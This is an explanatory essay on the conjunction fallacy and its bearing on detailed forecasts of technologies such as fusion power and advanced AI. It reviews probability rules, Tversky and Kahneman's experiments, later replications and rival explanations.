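# The conjunction effect in forecasts of rapid technological change, and what it means for precaution

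## What probability theory says about detailed forecasts

The conjunction effect is the tendency to judge a detailed claim more probable than a simpler claim that it implies. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported it as the "conjunction fallacy" in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). It is especially relevant to technology forecasts because people often present them as stories, with a builder and a sequence of events. Elementary probability theory shows why the tendency is an error, but it also limits what a critic can conclude from finding that someone has made that error.

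Take two forecasts about nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun:

- Before 2040, a fusion plant will supply electricity to a public grid.
- Before 2040, a fusion plant will supply electricity to a public grid. A private American company will have built the first such plant, and AI will have designed its magnets.

The second forecast reads better because it includes who does the work and why the work succeeds. But it cannot be more likely than the first, whatever one thinks about fusion.

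A conjunction is a claim that several things are all true, such as "A and B". Under the conjunction rule, "A and B" is never more probable than A alone or B alone. For example, a simple forecast might be that fusion power will reach a grid by 2040, and a detailed one that a private American company will get there first, using magnets designed by AI. If there were a thousand equally probable ways the years up to 2040 could go, fusion power might reach a grid in 200 of them. A private American company might be first in 100 of those 200, and AI might have designed the magnets in 50 of those 100. The simple forecast would then come true in 200 futures and the detailed one in 50. Different numbers could not make the detailed forecast more probable than the simple one, because the simple forecast comes true in every future in which the detailed one does. The two would be equally probable if only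 private American companies with AI-designed magnets could get fusion power onto a grid, since both forecasts would then come true in the same 200 futures.

The formal proof takes one line. It needs two of the standard axioms of probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out: no probability is negative, and when two events cannot both happen, the probability of getting one or the other is the sum of their probabilities. Writing P(A) for the probability of A, and splitting the futures with A into those with B and those without it:

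P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

P(A) equals P(A and B) plus P(A and not B). The last term is zero or more, so P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). In an everyday example from Tversky and Kahneman, the probability that the man in the next seat on a plane is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed.

The rule holds whether or not A and B are related, and whatever probabilities a person starts with. An enthusiast who puts fusion by 2040 at 90% and a sceptic who puts it at 1% must both rate the second forecast no higher than the first. The rule doesn't determine which starting number is right. It also ranks two forecasts only when one is the other with details added. "Norwegians will buy electric cars next year, and most of the cars will have four wheels and a radio" has more details than "a fusion plant will power Oslo next year",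 but is far more probable. So objecting that a forecast has too many details shows only that it is no more probable than the same forecast with fewer details. Many experiments have found that people often get even this comparison wrong.

### Conditional probability and chains of steps

How much probability a detail costs depends on what else has already happened. Conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened:

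P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is above zero

In the fusion example, the probability that a private American company reaches the goal first, given that somebody reaches it, is 100 out of 200, or one half. An assumption can change a probability a lot. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Conditional Probability* (2010) gives the example of a person picked from the whole world, who is almost certainly not an MIT student. The probability that the person is an MIT student is much greater given that they live in Cambridge, where MIT is.

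It is easy to confuse the probability of an event given a condition with the probability that both occur. Suppose a forecaster gives fusion a 20% chance of supplying the grid by 2040, but an 80% chance if a company runs a prototype with a net output of electricity by 2032. These estimates are consistent. If the prototype has a 10% chance, the probability of both a prototype by 2032 and fusion on the grid by 2040 is 10% × 80% = 8%, well under the 20% for fusion by any route. News of a working prototype would be a good reason to raise the 20% estimate, but adding a prototype to the forecast is not.

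That multiplication is the definition of conditional probability turned round: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). With a third event it becomes

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is the chain rule, and the course handout *Multiplication Rule and Law of Total Probability* extends it to any number of events. For the detailed fusion forecast, the rule gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 50 futures in a thousand, as before.

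When probabilities are multiplied together, the result shrinks faster than most people would guess. Max Harms, who works on AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog on an argument with five steps. If each step has a probability of 80%, the whole argument has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. At 90% a step, it is 59%. For the whole to have an even chance, each step would need about 87%. A plan can therefore be likely to fail even when each of its steps will probably work. Tversky and Kahneman made the same point in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), using the launch of a new product as their example. If a long series of things must all go right, the launch can be unlikely to succeed even when each of them is very likely.

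Multiplying the probabilities of a forecast's steps gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on all the steps before it. Ignoring this condition sometimes makes little difference. In the handout's exercise about dealing cards from a shuffled deck, the probability of two hearts followed by a diamond is 13/52 × 12/51 × 13/50, or 1.53%. Treating every card as an independent one-in-four chance gives 1.56%.

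If the jelly beans in a jar are all one colour, equally likely to be red, green or blue, the probability of drawing a hundred blue beans in a row is one third. The first bean is blue with probability one third, and if it is blue, so are all the others. Multiplying one third by itself a hundred times gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which is wrong because every factor after the first should be 1.

Most chains of steps in a technological forecast probably fall somewhere between the deck and the jar. A company that gets a fusion prototype working has shown that it has capable engineers and patient investors, and that the physics works, all of which affects its chances of building a full plant. To estimate the probability of the later step, a forecaster has to imagine that the earlier steps have already succeeded. Some forecasters don't do this, which is in large part why the multiple-stage objection,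 that splitting an event into many required steps makes it look less likely than it is, is persuasive. The conjunction rule still holds even in the jar, where drawing a hundred blue beans is exactly as probable as drawing one.

### Many routes to one outcome

A disjunction is a claim that at least one of several things is true, such as "A or B". Joining claims with "and" can only shrink the set of futures that fit, and joining them with "or" can only enlarge it. The formula is

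P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

with the last term there because simple addition would count the overlap twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works it through with a die. The probability of rolling an odd number is 3/6, and the probability of rolling less than 4 is also 3/6. But 1 and 3 belong to both groups, so the probability of one or the other is 4/6 and not 6/6.

An outcome can be likely even if each of the several ways it could happen is unlikely. *Judgment under Uncertainty* gives the example of a bag in which one marble in ten is red. Someone draws a marble seven times, putting it back after each draw. The probability of drawing red at least once is 52%, because the probability of missing it all seven times is 0.9⁷, or 48%.

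The same calculation gives a 48% chance that a chain of seven steps, each 90% likely to succeed, succeeds from end to end. The probability that every part works (a conjunction) and the probability that at least one part fails (a disjunction) must add up to one. A nuclear reactor, another example from 1974, can therefore have a real chance of failing although each of its components is very reliable, because it has a great many components and fails if any essential one does.

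Dependence between the routes pulls the total down. If all the beans in the jar are the same colour, and that colour is equally likely to be any of ten, the probability of at least one red bean in seven draws is 10%, the same as for one draw. Seven research programmes that all need the same undiscovered material are in much the same position. The argument that a technology is likely because there are many ways to reach it therefore depends on how separate those ways are. The chances also can't simply be added, since seven fully independent chances of 10% combine to about 52%, not 70%.

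People often confuse the claim that an exact story is improbable with the claim that something of that kind is improbable. Suppose fusion by 2040 has a probability of 20%, and one particular account of how it happens has a probability of 1%. A critic who calls that account improbable is correct. But if the critic proves that this account cannot happen, the probability of fusion by 2040 only falls to a little over 19%, because it could still happen in other ways.

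Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, argues in *Burdensome Details* that futurists need evidence for each detail of their elaborate stories. An acquaintance of his had been persuaded by a theory that universes replicate through black holes made by advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky answered that universes are more likely to replicate in some way than in that particular way. Evidence that universes replicate would support only that part of the theory. The claims about civilisations and black holes would need their own evidence, which tends to be missing when the theory is presented as a single story. He makes the same point about a story of nanotechnological war in which China refuses to abide by an arms-control agreement, asking how the storyteller knows it will be China.

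A reader who removes China from the scenario has shown only that the forecaster had no basis for naming the country that starts the war. Such a war could still be likely, so the general worry remains even though the specific one is weaker.

One way to keep an outcome separate from the stories that lead to it is to begin with the outcome and work back. The essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) does this for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. It supposes that within a decade or so the arrival of such AI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and considers which scenarios (possible futures, usually described as a sequence of linked events) could have led there. A reader who finds one scenario far-fetched can discard it and keep most of the concern. But a long list of scenarios does not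 by itself make the outcome likely. The outcome is at least as probable as the most likely scenario that leads to it, but ten scenarios with a probability of one in a thousand each contribute at most 1% together.

A forecaster who predicts "something of this kind" also needs to say, before the outcome is known, which events would count. If no grid has fusion power by 2040 and the forecaster then counts a laboratory record as close enough, the forecast could never have failed, and nobody should have given it a probability.

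This matters for timelines, which are forecasts of when a technology, here usually advanced AI, will arrive. A forecast of arrival "by 2030" covers every route to the technology and every date up to then. If the technology arrives by 2030, it has also arrived by 2035, so the earlier date can never be more probable than the later one. A month-by-month account of how the technology arrives in 2030 covers far fewer possibilities, so flaws in the account are only weak evidence about the date.

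Precaution means acting to reduce a possible harm before anyone knows whether or when it will come. A flood wall is useful whether the water comes from a storm or a burst dam, so the people deciding whether to build it need the probability of a flood from any cause. If a measure helps in only one scenario, as an export ban against a single country might, they need the lower probability of that scenario. A low probability for the whole class of scenarios is still not enough to decide what to do. Bentham's Bulldog, in the review that Harms answers, puts the probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers humanity at 2.6%, and still thinks the world should be doing "a lot more to stop AI catastrophe".

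## Experiments in which added detail made forecasts seem likelier

The best-known demonstration of the conjunction effect has nothing to do with forecasting. Tversky and Kahneman described a fictitious woman named Linda to 142 students at the University of British Columbia. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then had to pick the more probable of two statements:

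- Linda is a bank teller.
- She is both a bank teller and an active feminist.

85% of the students judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the experimenters left out the description and called Linda only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly. So people could handle the logic when they had no vivid character to match the statements against.

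### Floods, diplomacy and oil

In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the same university how probable various events were in 1983. Half read about a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half read about an earthquake in California that would cause a flood with the same death toll. California is in North America, so the second event cannot happen without the first. Yet the students who read about the earthquake and flood gave a higher probability than those who read about the flood alone.

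That July the two psychologists put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. Another pair of questions concerned a 30% drop in American oil consumption, with or without a dramatic rise in oil prices.

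| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Deadly flood in North America: 2.2% | Californian earthquake causing a deadly flood: 3.1% |
| Congress participants | US-Soviet suspension: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension: 0.47% |
| Congress participants | Fall in oil consumption: 0.22% | Price rise and fall in consumption: 0.36% |

The forecasters thus rated the invasion and suspension more than three times as probable as the suspension. All three differences were statistically significant.

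The figures in the table are geometric means. The geometric mean of three estimates is the cube root of their product, and for a hundred estimates it is the hundredth root. If three people answer 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the geometric mean is 1%, while the ordinary average is 3.7%, nearly all of it due to the 10% answer. The answer scale in these studies ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more, so a few high answers could have dominated an ordinary average.

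Each version went to different people because a forecaster who saw both might well notice that one event contains the other and adjust the numbers. Outside the laboratory, someone who reads a report about an invasion and the diplomatic break that follows rarely has a version without the invasion to compare it with. Tversky and Kahneman suggest for this reason that separate groups may give a more realistic view of everyday reasoning. The drawback is that the contradiction in Istanbul was between two groups rather than within one forecaster's answers, so it is evidence of error only if the groups would have given similar answers to the same question.

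These numbers also don't show which group was wrong. The people who read about Poland may have rated the whole story too high, or the people who read only about the suspension may have rated it too low because they couldn't think of how it would come about. If 0.47% was a fair estimate for the invasion and suspension together, a suspension for any reason was at least that likely. If only half of the possible suspensions would have involved an invasion, a fair estimate for a suspension was 0.94%, nearly seven times what the people who read only about it estimated.

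An experiment with words suggests that people can underestimate the simpler category. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel. The median answer was 13.4. Other students, asked about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, gave a median of 4.7, although every seven-letter "ing" word fits that pattern. Words such as "present" and "content" fit it too but are harder to recall. When students had a minute to list examples, they produced an average of 6.4 "ing" words and 2.9 words of the wider class. So a critic who cites Istanbul as a reason to lower the probability of every detailed forecast may be correcting the wrong number, and part of the correction could be to raise the estimate for the simple forecast.

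### Causes and motives

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the longer forecasts seemed likelier because of the links between their events, since an earthquake can cause a flood and an invasion would be a reason to break off relations. They tested the idea with a question about heart attacks. They told 115 students that a Mr F. had been chosen by chance from a health survey of men in British Columbia, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had at least one heart attack, or that he had had at least one and was over 55. Of the students, 58% chose the longer statement.

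They then removed the causal link by asking another 90 people about two unrelated men from the survey. The longer statement now said that Mr F. had had a heart attack and that Mr G. was over 55, and errors fell to 29%. Mr G. is as likely to be over 55 as Mr F. is, but his age has no bearing on Mr F.'s heart. Some of that fall reflects good reasoning, because a heart attack and being over 55 are more likely to occur together in one man than across two strangers. The mistake is to let the link make the pair seem more probable than the heart attack alone. The causal link cannot be the whole explanation, because 29% of people still made the error without it.

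Adding a motive similarly made a crime seem likelier. Students read about a mild-mannered importer, Mr P., who had a conviction for smuggling and was again under police investigation. They ranked several possible findings, with 1 for the most probable. For half of the students, the list included the possibility that he had killed an employee, which received an average rank of 3.17. For the other half, the list said he had killed the employee to keep him from talking to the police, and the average rank was 2.90. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than Mr P. being a drug addict, compared with 50% of the group given the motive. The version with the motive cannot be more probable, because it excludes killings for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence.

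From other problems of this type, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that adding a motive or cause tends to raise the judged probability of an act if it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to people anyway. They suggest the last condition may explain why the oil question produced a smaller effect than the Polish one, since a big fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise. This is a guess, and the flood question fits it poorly. An earthquake is not the first cause of flooding that comes to mind, yet naming it raised the estimate by a smaller proportion than naming the price rise did, although students, not forecasters, answered the flood question.

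People did follow the rule in one comparison that resembles a timeline. Ninety-six Stanford students ranked possible results by likelihood for a runner whose best time for the mile was 4:06. Nobody ranked a mile under 4 minutes above a mile under 4:06. But 76% ranked a mile under 4 minutes with a fast second half above at least one of its two parts, and 48% ranked it above both. People may likewise see more easily that a technology's arrival by a later date includes its arrival by an earlier one than that an outcome includes a
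 story about it.

### Expertise and stakes

The Istanbul result suggests that professional experience doesn't prevent the error. A study of doctors gives stronger evidence, because they saw the statements side by side. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital physicians problems such as one about a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in the lung. The physicians ranked how likely she was to have various symptoms. One option was partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such a patient, and another was both shortness of breath and partial paralysis. Over five problems, an average of 91% ranked the pair above the unusual symptom alone. They don't seem to have read "partial paralysis" as "partial paralysis and nothing else", since 60 of the 62 physicians who answered a question about this said they had taken it to be one symptom among possibly several.

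Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was easy to see. In a version of the Linda problem with eight statements to rank, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the conjunction error, about the same share as among students who had never studied statistics. When social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated fewer statements on a scale, 36% made the error.

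Added detail also made forecasts seem likelier in sport, where people expect chance to play a part. In October 1980, after Björn Borg had won his fifth Wimbledon title, 93 people ranked the likelihood of several outcomes if he reached the next final. Of the 93, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Winning fitted people's image of Borg, so adding it made the forecast seem likelier despite the lost set.

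In the dice experiment, players bet on which of several sequences would turn up somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same with a green in front. The longer one can't appear without the shorter one, so the shorter is always the better bet. Even so, 65% of those who could win $25 chose the longer sequence, as did 62% of those who played without a prize. The extra green made it look more like the product of a mostly green die.

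Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems to provoke errors, and they warn against using the error rates to estimate how common such errors are in ordinary life.

### Which questions reduce the error

In the Linda problem, the error persisted through most attempts to prevent it. When the experimenters reworded the shorter statement to make clear that Linda the bank teller might or might not be a feminist, 57% still rated the longer one higher. When students chose which statement to bet on, 56% chose the longer one. Tversky and Kahneman also gave students an argument for each answer. The correct argument was that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, but 65% of the students were convinced by the argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. In the dice problem, 76% recognised the correct argument when they read it.

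Another version of the survey question, about heart attacks, was easier. Students estimated what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. The experimenters varied whether students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, and whether they answered in percentages or in numbers of men out of 100. The table shows the share of students who gave a higher estimate for the combination than for heart attacks alone.

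| Form of the answer | No separate question about age | Age estimated first |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% | 31% |
| Number of men out of 100 | 25% | 11% |

Tversky and Kahneman think counting makes people picture groups of individuals, so they can see that one group is inside the other. Estimating the number of men over 55 first has a similar effect, because it makes people consider both groups before they estimate the overlap. A forecaster can use both methods by writing down a probability for each event in a scenario before giving one for the whole, and by asking in how many of a hundred possible futures each would happen.

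These formats help people who answer all the questions, but they may help much less when someone sees only the detailed version. In a large replication of the Linda problem, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) gave 1,032 people descriptions of characters and asked, for instance, how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers. Each person answered for only one category. The average estimate was about 10 for bank tellers and 19 for "bank tellers and feminists". Asking for counts did not remove the effect, presumably because nobody had two groups to compare.

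The replication followed three experiments from 2001 that the psychologists Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman designed together to settle a disagreement. Hertwig thought that "bank tellers and feminists" might suggest a mixed group, as "friends and colleagues" does, and that clearer wording would remove the effect. In the replication, the clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists" gave an average of nearly 20, so ambiguity doesn't seem to explain the result for Linda.

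Chandrashekar and colleagues also found no effect in one case. James, the son of a musician and a painter, dropped out of college and went to Asia to learn crafts. People estimated that 18 in 100 men like him were Republicans and that about 15 were Republicans and artists, which is consistent with the rule. Only one of the three experiments from 2001 had found the effect for James. Adding a fitting detail to an unlikely claim evidently does not always produce the effect.

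### Money, discussion and clearer bets

Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, doubted that the error matters much when people have something to gain and can talk to each other. They put the two Linda statements to 361 students in California. Among those who worked alone for a flat fee, 58% made the error, well below the 85% found in 1983. Among those who worked alone with a $4 reward for the correct answer, the rate was 33%. When students could discuss the question in groups of three before answering individually, the rate was 26% without the reward and 10% with it. They concluded that the fallacy was not a serious concern for economics.

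That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. All the students saw both statements, and those in the paid groups knew that one answer was correct, which was a strong hint to look for a catch. A committee discussing a long scenario will benefit in the same way only if someone thinks to break the scenario into its parts.

People still make frequent errors when they bet on the events themselves. *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (Sides, Osherson and colleagues, 2002) used bets and unambiguous wording to rule out the possibility that people had understood "probability" or "and" in some other sense. Errors were as frequent with bets as with ordinary questions about probability. *A Different Conjunction Fallacy* (Bonini, Tentori and Osherson) also discouraged people from reading "A" as "A but not B", and still found frequent errors.

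People also make the error when they have every number they need. In one game, a single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag, and a team of two wins only if both members draw blue. If the single player has two blue chips out of ten, and the team members have two and eight out of ten, the single player's chance is 20% and the team's is 16%. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, cite an earlier experiment in which 29% of adults backed the team when the single player's chance was low, and 9% when it was high. In their own three studies, adults who made more errors with the chips also tended to make more when judging descriptions of people. Thinking aloud reduced the errors about people but not the ones about chips, so advice to slow down and reason carefully may help with only some forecasts.

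### Physical events

Some psychologists expected that people would not make the conjunction error when judging moving objects. On one theory, people predict whether a tower of blocks will fall by running many rough simulations in their heads and counting how often it falls. Such a count, like a count of possible futures, could never break the conjunction rule.

In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) tested this with short videos of a falling ball and a cannonball that might strike it. The clips stopped before the outcome was clear. Sixty people gave an average chance of 37.4% that the ball would end up on the grass. When they saw the same scenes again, mixed in with others, they gave an average chance of 44.7% that the cannonball would hit the ball and the ball would then end up on the grass. No participant mentioned the repetition until a later question revealed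 it.

The gap stayed at about seven percentage points in a second experiment with 180 people, whichever of three wordings they read. One wording asked how likely it was "that both will happen" and gave the events in reverse order, so that they no longer sounded like cause and effect. In a third experiment, which used new scenes, the gaps ranged from four to ten points. In one scene, people thought it more likely that a tower would stand and a certain block was heavy than that the tower would stand.

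These scenes have no personality to match and no political story, so the effect is not limited to stereotypes or narratives. It may also have more than one cause, since Ludwin-Peery and colleagues mention follow-up work in which people who made larger errors on problems like Linda's also made larger errors about dice, but not about physical scenes.

### Technological forecasts and professional decisions

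None of the experiments above used a forecast about a new technology, and direct tests are scarce. A scenario-planning experiment from 2025 found no effect of complexity. The Istanbul study remains the closest, since it used professional forecasters, real questions about the coming year and an outcome with a cause attached. But its estimates were all below 1%, and an estimate of 0.14% has much more room to rise when people read about a cause than an estimate of 70% does. A direct test would be simple to run. One group would judge the simple forecast of fusion power by 2040, and another would judge the version with the American company and the AI-designed magnets.

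Organisations often use scenarios to decide what to build or buy, and seldom just to estimate a probability. The evidence on these decisions comes from field studies. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran workshops at three American transport agencies, where executives, planners and other specialists judged investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. In two of the workshops, participants judged the investments before seeing any scenario, again after working through one, and a third time after hearing how the investments had fared in all of them.

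The scenarios changed many judgments but had little effect on average confidence. At an ocean port, 70% of the judgments differed between the first round and the last, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. Earlier experiments with students had mixed results for confidence. Business students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios in one experiment, while psychology students became more confident in another.

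Seeing a single scenario did tend to shift experts' judgments in the direction it suggested. When experts at the port changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% of changes across all investments. When the investment was wasteful in their scenario, 69% of the changes were against it, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain at the start changed their minds much less often. The experts did not have to say how probable the scenario was, so the study does not test the conjunction rule. Experts could reasonably learn from a scenario that a railway would be useful in a situation they had overlooked, but they may also give too much weight to the only future they see, and the study cannot separate these two effects.

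Experts became more willing to leave their options open after a workshop in which they worked with several scenarios. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four investment strategies, which ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for a type of infrastructure. The share of choices for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards, and the share for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%. Phadnis and colleagues had no comparison group that discussed transport for the day without scenarios, so the discussion itself may have produced some of the change.

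## Why detail persuades, and when it should

Psychologists largely agree that the conjunction effect exists, but they still disagree about its cause, and the cause affects which estimate people should correct. People should lower their estimate of the detailed forecast if a good story misled them, but raise their estimate of the simple one if the story made them notice a possibility they had overlooked.

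### Resemblance and causes

Tversky and Kahneman think people let their estimate of an outcome's probability be guided by how well the outcome fits their mental model of whatever produces it, such as a person, a coin or the world economy. They call this fit representativeness. To measure fit separately from probability, they asked 88 students to rank statements about Linda by how closely she resembled the typical member of each group. 85% ranked "feminist bank teller" below "feminist" but above "bank teller". The average rankings for resemblance and for probability had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement.

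People can distinguish resemblance from frequency when a question makes them think about numbers. Among 105 Stanford students, 68% said that weighing 124 to 125 pounds was more representative of female students there than weighing over 135. In another group, 78% said more of the women weighed over 135 pounds than 124 to 125.

If this explanation is right, a detail makes a forecast more persuasive only if it suits the characters. Tversky and Kahneman also invented Bill, who was unimaginative and good at mathematics. Students thought he was less likely to be bored by music and play jazz than to fit either description alone.

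Resemblance can't be the whole explanation. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) cites a 1991 study in which Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen asked about the eyes and hair colour of aliens on imaginary planets. Nobody has a stereotype of these aliens, yet people made errors as often as in problems like Linda's when the separate claims were equally probable.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when a story contains a cause, a conditional probability distorts the estimate. People more naturally consider how likely a diplomatic break would be after an invasion than how likely both events are. The first probability is high and may pull up the estimate of the second. To check whether people were simply answering the conditional question instead of the one asked, Tversky and Kahneman asked 55 students what percentage of men over 55 had had a heart attack. The average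 answer was 59%. On the original question, students who made the conjunction error had given an average of 45% for men who were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. If those students had merely confused the two questions, their answers should have been closer to 59%.

If this explanation is right, readers overestimate a forecast's probability most when it includes an unlikely cause that would make the outcome very likely. In the earlier fusion example, a reader who starts from the 80% chance of success given a working prototype may not adjust all the way down to 8%, the correct probability that both happen.

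### Whether people misunderstand the question

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning, including the conjunction fallacy, do not violate probability theory. One of his arguments relies on frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens in a long series of cases. For a strict frequentist, the probability that one particular woman, Linda, is a bank teller has no meaning, so an answer about her cannot break the conjunction rule. Gigerenzer (2001) adds that rules of probability are not automatically the right standard for every problem, and that psychologists have imposed them without considering what a problem is about.

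Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, reply that any given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year. Most people would call that statement true, not meaningless, even though it concerns a single case. The reply is strong for forecasts, because a strict frequentist could not assign any probability to fusion by 2040. But it may not address Gigerenzer's objection. According to *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, by the philosopher Peter Vranas, Gigerenzer accepts that standards for single cases exist but objects that psychologists have assumed them dogmatically.

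Another possibility is that people misread the question, taking "A" to mean "A but not B", or "and" to mean something like "if". Tversky and Kahneman tested this on the question about Borg at Wimbledon by showing 56 students possible results, set by set, and asking which statements each result fitted. Nearly all the students understood that a match in which Borg lost the first set and then won counted as a case of "Borg will lose the first set". Misreading is also unlikely to explain the Istanbul result. The forecasters who judged only the suspension of relations had not seen the version with the invasion, so they had no reason to think the question excluded an invasion.

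Gigerenzer also held that the error disappears when people estimate frequencies. Kahneman and Tversky asked students to imagine 1,000 women who fit Linda's description. Of the 36 students who estimated the numbers of both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. When separate groups answered, the median estimate was 13 to 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for feminist bank tellers. Asking for frequencies therefore did not remove the effect, nor did it in the later replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues.

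Detail makes a statement more informative, so people have good reason to value it in conversation. A forecast of inflation between 6% and 9% may be more useful than one between 3% and 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Tversky and Kahneman accept that this preference may make the conjunction error harder to avoid. They doubt that it is the main cause, since people also make the error in bets and numerical estimates, where being informative has no benefit.

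### Support from the evidence

Vincenzo Crupi, Branden Fitelson and Katya Tentori proposed that a detail persuades when the available evidence supports it, meaning that the evidence makes the detail more probable than it was before. A detail can be probable without such support. *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation* (Fisk, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Tentori and colleagues about a man with a degree in violin performance. People made more errors when the added detail was that he gives music lessons than when it was that he owns an umbrella. Most people own umbrellas, but his degree is no evidence that he does.

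In a technological forecast, then, a detail that recent news has made more likely should persuade people more than one that was always nearly certain. After a series of reports about AI in engineering, adding "AI will have designed its magnets" should make a forecast about a fusion plant more convincing than adding "the plant will have a fence" would.

Fisk and colleagues tested the theory on 80 students and university staff. They found no significant link between how strongly people thought the evidence supported a detail and how often they made the error. But all the added details had some support, so the result is evidence against the idea that more support produces more errors, and provides little evidence about the difference between music lessons and umbrellas.

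### Correct reasoning with random mistakes

The explanations so far assume that people use something other than probability theory. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people follow the theory but make random mistakes. In their model, a person estimates a probability by searching memory and counting the cases in which the event happened. Each time, there is a small chance d of misreading a case, so that a "yes" counts as a "no" or the reverse. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is

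(1 − 2d) × P + d

The same idea can be applied to imagined futures. Suppose a forecaster thinks through 100 of them. Fusion power reaches a grid by 2040 in 10, and in 9 of those 10 a prototype was running by 2032. The forecaster has a 10% chance of misjudging each future. On average, the counts will be:

- Fusion on a grid: 10 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.1 = 18
- A prototype and fusion on a grid: 9 × 0.9 + 91 × 0.1 = 17.2

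The averages are in the right order but only 0.8 apart, and each count varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 3, the square root of 100 × 0.1 × 0.9. If the forecaster makes the two counts separately, the detailed forecast will come out higher about 38% of the time, and the two will tie about 9% of the time. If the prototype came first in only 2 of the 10 futures, the detailed forecast would come out higher only about 5% of the time.

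The model thus predicts that errors are most common when the simple claim is unlikely and the added detail is likely and closely connected with it. Experiments have found this pattern. The model also explains a result that some rival theories have trouble explaining. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is always zero. People's estimates of the four probabilities are often biased, but in two experiments by Costello and Watts the biases almost cancelled and the average total was close to zero. This isn't decisive evidence for the model because, as Costello and Watts acknowledge, a rival theory in which people take a weighted average of the separate probabilities predicts the same total.

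The original model cannot explain error rates above 50%, such as the 85% for Linda, though Costello and Watts extended it to account for them. The original model also can't explain why one group's average for a detailed forecast would exceed another's for the simple one, as happened in Istanbul, because the average estimate for a combination is never higher than for its parts. The detailed forecast could have a higher average if people make more mistakes about combinations than about single events. If the forecaster misjudged the combination in 15% of futures, the average count for the combination would be 21.3, above the 18 for fusion alone.

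Tversky and Kahneman had already rejected the general idea that people have consistent beliefs with some error on top, writing that they suspected "incoherence is more than skin deep". But some of the explanations can be true together, since a person can be drawn to a good story and also make random mistakes.

### Naming the ways an event could happen

Detail can also raise an estimate without making the forecast narrower. Unpacking an event means naming the ways it could happen, for instance by replacing "death due to an accident" with "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident". The two descriptions cover the same deaths, but people tend to give the second a higher probability.

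Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler explained this in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability is its share of the total:

judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for the alternative)

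Suppose someone's support is 2 for fusion by 2040 and 8 for failure, so they judge fusion 20% likely. Mentioning private companies, government programmes and any other route might raise the support for fusion to 3, and its judged probability to 3/11, or 27%. Listing ways to fail might instead raise the support for failure to 12, and lower the judged probability of fusion to 2/14, or 14%. In either case, the person may have been reminded of some possibilities but has learned nothing new about fusion.

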